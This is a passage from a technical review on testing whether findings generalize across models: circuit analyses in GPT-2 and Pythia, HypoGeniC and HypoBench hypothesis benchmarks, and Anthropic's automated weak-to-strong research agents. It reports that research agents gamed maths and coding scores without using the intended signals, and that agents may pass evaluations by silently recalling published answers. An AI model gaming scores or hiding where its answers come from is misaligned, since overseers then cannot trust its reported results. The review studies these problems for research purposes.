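|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Attend from the second "John" to the first | (0,1), (0,10), (3,0) | none |
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word | (2,2), (4,11) | (2,6) |
| Induction | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first | (5,5), (5,8), (5,9), (6,9) | (4,6), (4,11), (5,0) |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Steer the name movers away from "John" | (7,3), (7,9), (8,6), (8,10) | (6,6), (7,2), (7,9) |
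| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise her score | (9,6), (9,9), (10,0) | (8,2), (8,10), (9,4), (10,7) |
| Negative name mover | Lower the scores of names they attend to | (10,7), (11,10) | (9,1) |
| Copy suppression | Lower the scores of earlier words that the model is already likely to repeat | not a separate class | (8,9), (9,5) |

In GPT-2 small, the duplicate token and induction heads detect that "John" is repeated. The S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name movers, which attend to "Mary" because the circuit has ruled out "John". The two models' lists share three head numbers besides (10,7), and only (7,9) has the same role in both.

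### What a tester would have to measure

Suppose a research agent has reported the GPT-2 small circuit and a tester wants to know whether Pythia-160M has it too. A weak standard would only require the tester to find some heads that do a similar job, such as heads that attend to "Mary" from the last word and raise its score. Meeting this standard adds very little to the observation that the model can do the task. Attention heads are the only components of these models that carry information from one word to another, so any such model that answers "Mary" must have heads that bring information about her to the end of the sentence.

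A middle standard requires the same functional classes of heads to interact in the same way. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tested this in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They counted a head as part of a class if it scored above 10% on a test of that class's typical behaviour and removing its contribution reduced the logit difference between the two names. They measured three links: from the induction and duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers and copy suppression heads, and from the name movers and copy suppression heads to the output.

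The score for a link is the effect of disabling one class of heads along that route, divided by the effect of disabling everything that could have an influence along it. If disabling all the heads upstream of the name movers reduced the logit difference by 2.0, and disabling only the S-inhibition heads reduced it by 1.2, the score would be 60%. The real scores were generally above 50% in every model, and above 70% for the name movers and copy suppression heads.

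Tigges and colleagues also repeated these measurements during training. Individual heads changed roles. For example, head (4,6) of Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The scores for the links stayed fairly stable, so the middle standard captures something that lasts longer than the roles of individual heads.

Even so, the models don't match perfectly. Pythia-160M has no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while larger Pythia models do. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found all the components of the circuit in GPT-2 medium, but that model's one active negative mover head attends only to the second mention of the subject, so it lowers the score of the wrong name and helps the model. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads attend to all the names.

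Whether such differences count as failures depends on the original claim, so the tester should decide which classes and links are essential before looking at the second model. Duplicate token heads seem dispensable because induction heads can also detect the repetition. A model without anything like S-inhibition heads would be solving the task differently.

A strong standard requires interventions on the second model to have the effects expected from the original circuit. For example, the tester could corrupt the information that the S-inhibition heads carry about the position of "John". The name movers should then attend less to "Mary" and more to "John", and the logit difference should fall. Tigges and colleagues observed this pattern in Pythia, but they counted a head as an S-inhibition head only if it fit the pattern. Any head that behaved differently would have been excluded, so the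 result can't also serve as an independent test of the prediction.

For an independent test, the tester could select heads by their attention on one set of prompts, write down the expected direction and rough size of the effect, and then intervene on those heads while the model processes new prompts. Repeating the intervention on randomly chosen heads from the same layers would show whether the effect is specific to the selected heads.

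### Reuse of a circuit for another task

The best early example of a test at the strong standard uses a different task with the same model. Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect-object task with Colored Objects, in which a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the pencil's colour. In both tasks, the model must pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it. In GPT-2 medium, the two circuits together contained 32 attention heads, of which 25 (78%) were in both. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two.

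This overlap depends on the cutoff Merullo and colleagues chose, which was the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the analysis. They say they have no exact way to quantify overlap. But overlap isn't inevitable, since they report essentially none in GPT-2 small between the indirect-object circuit and the one for completing "The war lasted from 1732 to 17".

The intervention by Merullo and colleagues is more convincing than the overlap between the two circuits. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts correctly. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of ruling out the wrong ones. The researchers used what they had learned from the indirect-object task to adjust four heads in the middle layers, so that this part of the circuit worked as it does in that task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the heads in later layers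 also changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

Other results from 2024 were mixed. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites induction heads as components that several circuits reuse, but reports that methods for finding circuits generalize poorly to adversarial examples (inputs chosen to make them fail). Nainani and colleagues changed the wording of the indirect-object prompts and found that GPT-2 small reused the circuit with additional connections.

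*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews some of this work and concludes that neither reuse nor failure should be presumed in a new setting. In the paper's own experiment, the researchers selected a set of heads using symbolic prompts, then measured the effect of intervening on those heads on ordinary-language prompts. For comparison, they tested an equally large set selected on the ordinary-language prompts. The set selected on symbolic prompts had positive effects, which supports partial reuse.

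Both versions of that task ended in a yes-or-no answer, however, so the shared heads might have handled the answer and not the reasoning before it. The overlap that Merullo and colleagues found is ambiguous in a similar way, since both of their tasks end with copying a word. To show that two tasks share more than the last step, a tester should include a third task that shares only that step with them.

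### Published circuits as an answer key

Haklay and colleagues studied an agent that explains circuits, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received 20 prompts and the heads of a known circuit, in some cases with other components. It then ran experiments to work out the function of each component, and a second step grouped similar ones together. GPT-5 judged the results by matching the agent's explanations to those that human researchers had published. There were six cases:

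- indirect objects in GPT-2 small
- indirect objects in Pythia-160M
- completing a range of years in GPT-2 small
- three-letter acronyms in GPT-2 small
- Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium
- keeping track of which object is in which box in LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta

The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass. Some disagreements arguably arose because the published explanations were wrong. Head (2,6) of Pythia-160M is supposedly a previous token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. In LLaMA-7B, researchers had classified head (14,13) as fetching the correct object, yet it attended most to that object in just 2% of 500 examples. Two heads can therefore share a published label without behaving alike, which is a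 problem for any test that relies on the functional axis.

A more serious problem is that the agent may already know the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it correctly listed all 16 heads in five of the six classes for GPT-2 small, plus two heads that don't belong. GPT-5, which was meant to be the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. Its answers also contained mistakes, but neither different wording nor a few mistakes can rule out recall.

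Claude didn't recognize the box-tracking circuit, but it still guessed a high-level algorithm close to the published one. An informed guess can look like a discovery here because there are a limited number of plausible ways to look up an object in a box.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the systems relied on evidence by mixing the experimental results for the indirect-object task with randomly shuffled copies. Accuracy hardly changed with moderate noise but fell sharply once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so memory alone can't explain the performance. But an agent that remembers a hypothesis and checks it against the data would produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how well the systems would do on a circuit they had never read about.

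### When the literature already covers the second model

This matters for generalization tests because researchers have often already studied the obvious second models. For example, an evaluator agent testing the indirect-object finding on Pythia-160M might remember the work of Tigges and colleagues, predict name movers, look for them and record a PASS. The verdict may be true, but it is not evidence about the research agent's work, because the evaluator would have reached it even if the research agent's experiment had failed, as it did in the indirect-object replication that Bai and colleagues describe. The evaluator might also repeat errors in the literature, such as the doubtful label for head (2,6).

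It is unknown how often evaluator agents answer from prior knowledge instead of testing the model, because Haklay and colleagues tested research agents, and their direct recall test for indirect objects was about GPT-2 small. The risk is greatest at the weak standard, where an informed guess is enough even for a model that nobody has studied. It is much smaller at the strong standard, because the literature is unlikely to include how much a particular intervention changes the results on new prompts.

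Using an unpublished model or a new seed reduces the risk that an evaluator passes by recalling published results. An evaluator that lists the heads of the standard Pythia-160M from memory will probably name the wrong ones for a different seed. A tester can get a similar effect without a new model by reordering the heads within each layer, which changes their numbers but not what the model computes. Neither precaution prevents the evaluator from remembering the roles that heads play in published circuits, so it should also have to predict something that can't be inferred from those circuits.

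Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what it writes (OV), and define the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the model's next-word probabilities change. To check a grouping, they compare a, a head's average distance to the others in its group, with b, its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is (b − a) ÷ max(a, b), which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and negative when the head would fit better elsewhere.

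On the five tasks with results, the groups published by human researchers had average scores between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, though its best run on acronyms reached 0.30, above the human researchers' 0.16. On four of the tasks, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the published ones. On the fifth, the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M, the correlation was only 0.03.

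The swap test compares heads within one model. A tester can't simply move a head from GPT-2 small into Pythia-160M, because each model represents information in its own way and the head's weights only fit the model they were trained in. The test can still check whether the name movers an evaluator claims to have found in the second model are interchangeable with one another, but not whether they do the same thing as the name movers in the first. For that, the tester has to compare the two groups' links and the effects of intervening on each group.

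## Hypotheses in plain language, tested on other datasets and by other models

Findings written as sentences are much easier to transfer to another model than a circuit is. For example, a research agent might report that deceptive hotel reviews mention fewer concrete details than genuine ones. A person or any language model can read this sentence and use it to label a review.

"New model" therefore has a different meaning in the hotel example, where the reviews are the object of study and the model is only a reader that applies the same sentence to them. If a second reader does badly on the same reviews, the sentence may be vague or the reader weak. When a tester looks for the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M, the new model is itself the object of study, and the circuit may not exist in it. With a finding such as "model M refuses requests that mention weapons", a tester can replace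 M to learn how general the finding is, or replace the reader to learn whether the sentence is clear enough to use.

### Generating and scoring hypotheses

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, introduced a procedure called HypoGeniC, which produces such sentences from labelled examples:

1. A language model reads a few labelled examples and writes hypotheses that might explain the labels. These form a "bank".
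2. For each further training example, the model predicts the label several times, each time using one of the hypotheses with the highest rewards.
3. The procedure updates the reward of each hypothesis it used, according to whether the prediction was right.
4. If enough hypotheses fail on an example, it goes into a pool of mistakes. Once the pool holds ten examples, the model writes new hypotheses to explain them, and the bank keeps those with the highest rewards.

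The reward of hypothesis i is

r_i = (correct predictions ÷ n_i) + α × √(log t ÷ n_i),

where n_i is the number of examples on which the model has tried the hypothesis, t is the number of training examples so far, and α sets how much to favour hypotheses with few trials. Suppose α is 0.5 and t is 100. A hypothesis that was right on 18 of 25 examples gets 0.72 + 0.21 = 0.93, while one that was right on 75 of 100 gets 0.75 + 0.11 = 0.86. The first ranks higher for now because it might turn out to be better than its record.

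This only works when somebody already has the right labels. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) points out that the labels let an external algorithm validate the hypotheses, so the language model doesn't have to judge its own ideas.

Zhou and colleagues used 200 training and 300 test examples from each of four datasets. The first was artificial, with customers who always buy shoes that match their shirt. The second contained hotel reviews, half of them fictitious. The third contained pairs of headlines, labeled by which got more clicks, and the fourth contained pairs of tweets, labeled by which got more retweets. They scored the hypotheses by having a model predict the test labels using either the single best hypothesis or several together.

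One of Zhou and colleagues' scores should be ignored because chance alone would produce nearly the same result. They report an average accuracy of 88.6% on hotel reviews when the model may pick, after the fact, whichever hypothesis gives the right answer, and they take this as a sign of quality. Three hypotheses that worked like independent coin flips would include a right answer 87.5% of the time.

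### New readers and new hotels

The cross-model experiment used three models that were current at the time. The table gives accuracy on hotel reviews, where guessing gets about 50%.

| Hypotheses written by | Read by Claude-2.1 | Read by Mixtral | Read by GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-2.1 | 67.3% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Mixtral | 69.7% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3% | 62.0% | 57.3% |

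Zhou and colleagues conclude that the hypotheses generalize across models. Accuracy doesn't collapse when a different model applies the hypotheses, but it depends far more on which model applies them than on which model wrote them. Average accuracy ranges from 58.2% to 70.8% across the three models that applied the hypotheses, but only from 62.6% to 64.9% across the three that wrote them. GPT-3.5-turbo's hypotheses did best when Claude applied them, either because Claude is better at following them or because it has more background knowledge about fake reviews.

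Claude's accuracy without any hypothesis was 31%, well below chance. Unless Claude often failed to give a valid answer, it could tell the two kinds of review apart but assigned the labels the wrong way round. A hypothesis would then only have needed to reverse the labels, so the low accuracy doesn't rule out prior knowledge.

For the out-of-distribution test, Zhou and colleagues used reviews of hotels in four cities, taken from different websites. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.7% for Claude, from 63.0% to 64.7% for Mixtral and from 57.3% to 60.7% for GPT-3.5-turbo. With 300 test reviews, the margin of error is about five points, so it is safer to conclude that accuracy didn't fall than that it rose. Accuracy fell by 10 and 11 points for two models that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on the Chicago reviews, although one of them, Llama-2-7B, still had the highest accuracy at 78.7%.

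The hypotheses may have held up because they describe deception in general, while the fine-tuned models had learned quirks of the Chicago reviews. But if the model applying them relied on what it already knew about lying, its accuracy would also not drop on reviews from new cities.

### HypoBench

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of test into a benchmark, *HypoBench*, with 194 datasets covering seven real and five synthetic tasks. Three of the real tasks use the hotel reviews, headlines and tweets. The other four are recognizing AI-written stories, persuasive arguments, papers that will be highly cited, and signs of stress in Reddit posts. Each real task has a second dataset from a different source or domain.

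HypoBench defines generalizable hypotheses as ones that remain useful outside their original context. Liu, Huang and colleagues measure how accurate predictions are on the second dataset, and again when a different model reads the hypotheses. The definition doesn't include related tasks, such as applying a hypothesis about fake hotel reviews to fake restaurant reviews.

The table shows average accuracy on the out-of-distribution data. In each column, the same model writes the hypotheses and reads them.

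| What the reader gets | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hypothesis | 61.8% | 60.1% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| A few labelled examples | 65.7% | 68.9% | 72.5% | 66.9% |
| Hypotheses written without data | 62.4% | 63.4% | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| HypoGeniC hypotheses | 71.2% | 77.8% | 72.3% | 70.0% |
| HypoGeniC plus published literature | 75.3% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 74.9% |

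A small Llama model fine-tuned on each task scored 77.3% on data from new sources, down from 84.7% on data from the original source. The best hypotheses therefore match the fine-tuned model on new sources, and a person can read them.

Liu, Huang and colleagues report the same average, 62.9%, with hypotheses generated without data and with no hypothesis, although they write that the hypotheses do better on average. The improvement appears only when the model has seen labelled data.

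### Planted hypotheses

Nobody knows the complete explanation of why some tweets get more retweets, so accuracy is the only available measure on real tasks like this one. For the synthetic tasks, Liu, Huang and colleagues chose the explanation themselves. They picked some features z, calculated the label y from them with a rule f, and wrote a text x that expresses the features. In the college admission task, for example, the rule might be that students with an A in maths and at least one publication get in. The model gets only the texts and labels, and has to work out which features matter and how they determine the label.

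The benchmark can then measure discovery directly. The hypothesis discovery rate is

HDR = FDR × RC,

where FDR is the share of true features that the model found and RC is the average correctness, from 0 to 1, of what it claimed about them. If a rule has four features and the model finds three, with correctness scores of 1, 1 and 0.4, then FDR is 0.75, RC is 0.8 and HDR is 60%. False hypotheses cost nothing. A model that listed the four true features along with fifty irrelevant ones could score 100%, which is why the benchmark also reports accuracy.

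DeepSeek found 93.8% of the planted hypotheses when there was one true feature and no noise. This fell to 40.0% with noisier labels and to 38.3% with more irrelevant features. Rules that combined two features were no harder than simple ones, but the best model reached only 38.8% on deeper combinations.

GPT-4o graded these answers. In a check on 100 pairs of hypotheses, it agreed with human annotators about whether a feature matched almost as much as they agreed with each other. It was less reliable when scoring correctness on a five-point scale. Its scores were within one point of the humans' scores 78% of the time, while the humans were within one point of each other 97% of the time.

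Later benchmarks are designed to avoid relying on a list of answers. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) notes that a proposal can be true without matching any planted hypothesis, or can name the right variables but get the direction or conditions wrong. Its benchmark, OpenHypBench, consists of simulated worlds whose causal mechanisms only the evaluator knows. Some contain a Simpson's reversal, in which a trend in the whole dataset reverses within each subgroup. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks based on empirical data generally lack fully specified mechanisms, and tries to combine such mechanisms with the complexity of real scientific data.

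HypoBench tests generalizability only on real tasks, but the correct answers are known only for its synthetic ones. A benchmark could test generalizability with known answers by planting a rule in one dataset and a different rule in a second, then asking an evaluator whether a hypothesis from the first transfers. This would provide findings known not to transfer, which the study of MechEvalAgent lacked.

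### With the finding and without it

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of whether a person has understood something about a model. The person sees a new input, and perhaps the model's output, and predicts a property of them, such as whether the model would rate the answer as good. The tester then compares the prediction with the true value. For example, someone who has learned that a model rates flowery answers highly should be able to predict its ratings of new answers.

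A high score alone doesn't show that the finding helped, because the person might have guessed that the model likes flowery language. The natural extension is to compare two readers who differ only in whether they have the finding:

informativeness = accuracy with the finding − accuracy without it.

MechEvalAgent's discarded question designer had a similar purpose. HypoBench allows the calculation for language models as readers, by subtracting each reader's accuracy without a hypothesis from its accuracy with each writer's hypotheses. The differences on out-of-distribution data, in percentage points, are as follows.

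| Hypotheses written by | GPT reads | Qwen reads | Llama reads | DeepSeek reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +13.5 | +8.9 | −2.4 | +5.0 |
| Qwen | +2.9 | +17.9 | +1.4 | +11.5 |
| Llama | +4.3 | +14.7 | +9.3 | +9.7 |
| DeepSeek | +3.9 | +14.9 | +5.5 | +12.0 |

Liu, Huang and colleagues describe the cross-model generalizability as good, particularly among Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, where changing the model that reads the hypotheses lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. The gains from the hypotheses look more uneven. Qwen's hypotheses raised Qwen's score by 17.9 points but Llama's by only 1.4, which is too little to distinguish from zero when standard errors are typically 2 to 4 points. Llama also did at least as well with a few labelled examples (72.5%) as with any other model's hypotheses.

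All four models gained most from their own hypotheses. HypoGeniC probably encourages this, because its reward is the accuracy of the model that writes the hypotheses. It keeps a hypothesis that this model applies well, even if the wording is unclear to other models, and drops a true one that this model misapplies. Having several models read the hypotheses during training might help, but the test would then need a new model.

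### What the model already knew

Even a large gain doesn't show that the research agent discovered anything. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2025) asked models to write hypotheses for five tasks, with and without labelled examples. With the simplest method, GPT-4o's hypotheses had an average accuracy of 62.1% without examples and 62.7% with them. With HypoGeniC, the average was 63.8% without examples and 63.0% with them.

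The researchers also reversed the labels, so that the model saw genuine reviews marked as fake. Accuracy fell by about 4.5 points on hotel reviews and generally by less than three points on the other tasks. If the model had learned only from the examples, it would have reversed its hypotheses too, and an accuracy of 68% would have become 32%.

Their results also show why comparing a reader's accuracy with and without the hypothesis isn't enough. GPT-4o labelled 51.4% of hotel reviews correctly with no hypothesis and 69.0% with the best one. The 69.0% matches their result for hypotheses that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any labelled reviews, using only feedback on the accuracy of its earlier attempts. The model apparently had information about fake reviews that it didn't use until it had written that information down.

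This conflicts with HypoBench, where hypotheses based on data were about ten points better than those written without it. The two studies share only the hotel task, and Liu, Yu and He gave HypoGeniC at most 50 examples and a bank of five hypotheses, so they may have underestimated what it can learn. Their version without examples still used labels to rank the hypotheses. These results may mean that models get most of their ideas from what they already know, and that the data mainly help to select the good ones. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) divides the work in this way. One agent proposes hypotheses from its prior beliefs, and another tests them on the dataset.

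HypoBench's inverted college admission task gives more precise evidence, because the true rules are known. In this version, students with an F in maths were admitted, and three of the four models still found the rule when it was simple. With more features or deeper rules, the average discovery rate fell below 15%. Models can therefore learn something they don't expect if the pattern is obvious. The ordinary version is a weaker test of discovery, because models found over half of its easiest planted rules without looking at any data.

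A tester could also ask models for the probability that each claim holds before revealing the results. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) does this with claims about how changes to a neural network's design affect its accuracy. A confirmed claim is better evidence of discovery if the models gave it a 20% probability than if they gave it 95%.

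### Controls

Each of these controls rules out a different explanation for a good score on new data.

| What the reader gets | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The task with no hypothesis | The reader could already do the task |
| The opposite hypothesis | The reader ignores the hypothesis and uses its own knowledge |
| An irrelevant hypothesis of similar length | Any extra instruction improves the answers |
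| The hypothesis, with the purpose of the task hidden | The reader combines the hypothesis with what it knows about the task |
| A hypothesis the agent wrote before seeing data | The agent's experiment contributed nothing |

On a two-label task, a model that gets 75% of answers right with the true hypothesis should get about 25% right with its opposite, if it follows instructions faithfully. If it still gets 75%, the hypothesis had no effect. When Liu, Yu and He removed task-specific knowledge from the prompt, GPT-4o still got about 64% right on hotel reviews with the best hypotheses, so it seems to have been applying them.

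None of these controls can detect a shortcut that both datasets share, because it predicts the labels in both. Suppose genuine reviews are longer than fake ones in both sets of hotel reviews. Longer reviews contain more details, so the hypothesis about concrete details would pass every test in the table even if liars include as many details per sentence as honest reviewers. Both sets come from papers co-written by Myle Ott, so they are more likely to share such features than sets collected by unrelated teams.

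A tester could choose data in which the shortcut can't work, such as genuine and fake reviews of equal length, or reviews from a source where the fakes are longer. The tweets Zhou and colleagues used rule out some shortcuts, because both tweets in a pair have the same author and topic, so a famous author can't explain why one did better. Their headlines come from experiments that showed different readers different headlines for the same article. But each headline appeared with a picture, and the dataset includes only the text, so some headlines may have won because of the picture.

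## Weak-to-strong training methods that transferred unevenly

A tester can check a plain-language hypothesis on new data by having a model read it, but checking a training method requires training a model again. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran such checks on methods that research agents at Anthropic had developed. The agents' best method worked almost as well on maths problems as on the chat data they had used to develop it, but only half as well on code. Another method made the results on code worse, and a trial on one of Anthropic's commercial models had no measurable effect.

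### The weak-to-strong problem

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen once models became more capable than the people rating them. Since no such models existed, they used a small language model in place of the human raters and a larger one in place of the more capable model. The small model labeled a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels. They hoped the large model could already do the task and needed the labels only to identify which task to do, in which case it might not copy the mistakes.

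Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which requires three accuracy scores. The weak score is the small model's accuracy after training on correct labels. The weak-to-strong score is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and the strong ceiling is its accuracy after training on correct labels. In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025),

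PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak).

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, and the large model gets 80% when trained on correct labels and 75% when a new method trains it on the small model's labels. The PGR is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. It would be 0 if the large model only matched the small model, 1 if it did as well as it does with correct labels, and negative if it did worse than the small model.

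PGR makes different tasks look more comparable than they are, because the size of the gap varies. One extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR when the gap is 20 points, but 0.20 when the gap is 5 points, so random variation in accuracy affects the PGR four times as much with the smaller gap.

Weak-to-strong training methods transferred unevenly even before research agents worked on the problem. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, they typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks, and nearly 80% after changing the training objective to encourage confident predictions. None of their methods worked consistently across settings, and they did particularly poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

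### Nine agents and three tasks

Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated computing environment and a deliberately vague research direction, and could share findings and code with the others. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, openly available models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the models was large and each training run took less than two hours.

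There were three tasks, each with two possible answers and two test sets.

| Task | Source of training data and first test set | Source of out-of-distribution test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference: which of two answers is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Maths: is this solution correct? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, in 2024 and 2025 |
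| Coding: is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The agents developed their methods on the chat task by repeatedly making changes and keeping those that raised the score. They never received the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Wen and colleagues reserved maths and coding for transfer tests because their agents had found ways to score well on those tasks without using either the teacher's labels or the student's abilities.

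Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work costing about $18,000. A separate team of nine agents without assigned directions quickly converged on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score. The agents found much better methods for this dataset, but 0.97 is the best of very many attempts on the same test questions.

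Wen and colleagues worried that the agents might accumulate tricks that fit only one dataset. They measured each idea's complexity by counting lines of code and pseudocode and having Claude rate the code. Complexity rose with PGR at first, then stayed nearly constant while PGR kept rising. This makes it less likely that the later gains came from adding more tricks, but even a simple method can rely on a quirk of its dataset.

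### The rule for transferring a method

For the transfer tests, Wen and colleagues took two ideas that agents had discovered on the chat task and applied them to maths and coding. They allowed themselves to tune the hyperparameters, but not to add or remove components of the method.

The case for allowing tuning is that good settings often depend on the model and dataset. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed image classifiers, first on a benchmark with ten kinds of image and then on one with a hundred. Switching off mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on the first benchmark, but switching it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points on the second, where the model was about four times the size. The agent had carried over its old settings without rechecking them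 and needed several more experiments to recover. The paper recommends treating such settings as "locally valid".

The argument for forbidding changes to the method is that a tester who is allowed to replace components can eventually get something to work on almost any dataset. That success would be evidence for the tester's new method, not the one the agent reported.

Settings and components can be hard to tell apart. Switching mixup off could count as changing a setting or removing a component. Overlap Density, one of the agents' methods, ranks training examples by a weighted sum of four signals, so a tester can remove a component without editing the code by setting one weight to zero. A tester could deal with this ambiguity by listing the adjustable settings and their permitted ranges in advance.

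Tuning also requires feedback from the new dataset. If testers try fifty settings and report the highest score, they have done some hill-climbing themselves, so they should choose the settings on one part of the data and report the score on another. Wen and colleagues don't say how many settings they tried or which data they used to choose between them.

### Results on maths and coding

The exact scores come from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's news article about the study.

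| Method | PGR on maths | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method (0.97 on chat) | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Another high-scoring method | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The best method's 0.47 on coding was still about twice the score of the best human-tuned method. The transfer was therefore a success if the goal was to improve on earlier methods, but a failure if the gap was expected to close almost completely on code as well. Anthropic doesn't give a coding figure for the other method, but "worse" presumably means a negative PGR, with the student less accurate than its teacher.

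Wen and colleagues attribute the negative result to the method's heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions (its answers before any training on the task), which were much weaker on code than on maths.

A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose the teacher is right 65% of the time, the student's zero-shot predictions are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each question has two possible answers, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The student is right in 68% of these disagreements, so letting it overrule the teacher improves the labels. If the student's zero-shot predictions are right only 50% of the time, it is right in 35% of the disagreements. Letting it overrule the teacher then replaces more correct labels than incorrect ones, and the student trains on the worse labels.

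Wen and colleagues conclude that how well an agent's idea generalizes depends on which of the model's capabilities it exploits. This explanation is more useful than a list of passes and failures because testers can use it to predict where the method should work. Before using the method on a new task, they can measure the student's zero-shot accuracy on a small labelled sample, which takes much less compute than a full training run. The explanation is still a hypothesis, though, because it rests on only two new tasks. Tasks on which the student's zero-shot accuracy falls between its accuracy on maths and on code would be a good test.

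There is no similar explanation for why the best method's score halved on coding. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the best one, which had a PGR of 0.97.

### Which method did Anthropic try on Claude Sonnet 4?

The maths and coding tests used new tasks but the same models. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system and a different dataset of chat preferences. Their best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

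Published accounts differ on which method this was. Wen and colleagues identify it as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task, and call it "one of AARs' top-performing ideas" (AARs, or automated alignment researchers, are the agents). Anthropic's news article calls it "the AARs' most effective method". Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, repeated that description in *Import AI 454* under the label "Doesn't generalize". The news site The Decoder, in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, wrote of the "winning method" and reported that the effect vanished in production.

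The technical post is probably right that the method tried on Sonnet 4 was EM Posterior, because it names the method and its explanation of the failure refers to a step that EM Posterior contains. If so, the study didn't test the 0.97 method on a production model, though anyone who read only the last three accounts would conclude that this method had failed on Sonnet 4. The results would then show that the 0.97 method transfers to maths and partly to coding with the same two Qwen models, and that a lower-scoring method didn't noticeably help Sonnet 4.

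Wen and colleagues call the methods used in the maths and coding tests "representative", while Anthropic calls them the two highest-performing. The difference matters because Wen and colleagues don't name the method that failed on coding. It might have been EM Posterior, which also relies heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions. If so, a poor zero-shot signal would explain the failures on both coding and Sonnet 4. But if it was the agents' second-best method, it can't have been EM Posterior, since at least one method besides the best scored 0.93.

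### The missing signal

EM Posterior tries to correct the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It has four steps:

1. Ask the untrained student which of two answers, A or B, is better, using several prompts and presenting the answers in both orders. Each time, record the margin, log p(A) − log p(B), where p is the probability the student gives to each choice.
2. Estimate how reliable each of the teacher's labels is. The estimate depends on the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary between prompts, and whether they favour the same answer as the teacher.
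3. Use Bayes' rule to combine the margins with the teacher's label, which gives a probability that A is the better answer.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its new predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and recalculate the probabilities. Do this twice.

EM stands for expectation–maximization, a standard technique that alternates between estimating unknown labels and refitting a model to them.

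Suppose the teacher chooses B on an example where its labels are right 70% of the time. If the student's margin corresponds to a 90% probability that A is better, the odds in favour of A are

(0.90 ÷ 0.10) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70) = 3.9,

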